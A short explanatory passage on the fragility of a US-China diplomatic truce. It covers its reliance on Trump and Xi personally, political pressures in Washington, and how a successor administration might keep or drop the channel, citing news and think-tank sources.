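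The talks also depend heavily on the two presidents. Chan says Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" to engage. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi at Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, and it expected them to meet again in Miami in December. Politics in Washington could weaken the truce long before Trump's term ends in January 2029. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists Washington's shifting political balance, the new chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of the relationship. Trump's successor could keep the channel, replace it or stop using it. Asia Society notes that each new American administration also replaces many of the officials who run such talks, so even a successor who wanted to continue would have to rebuild much of the expertise.
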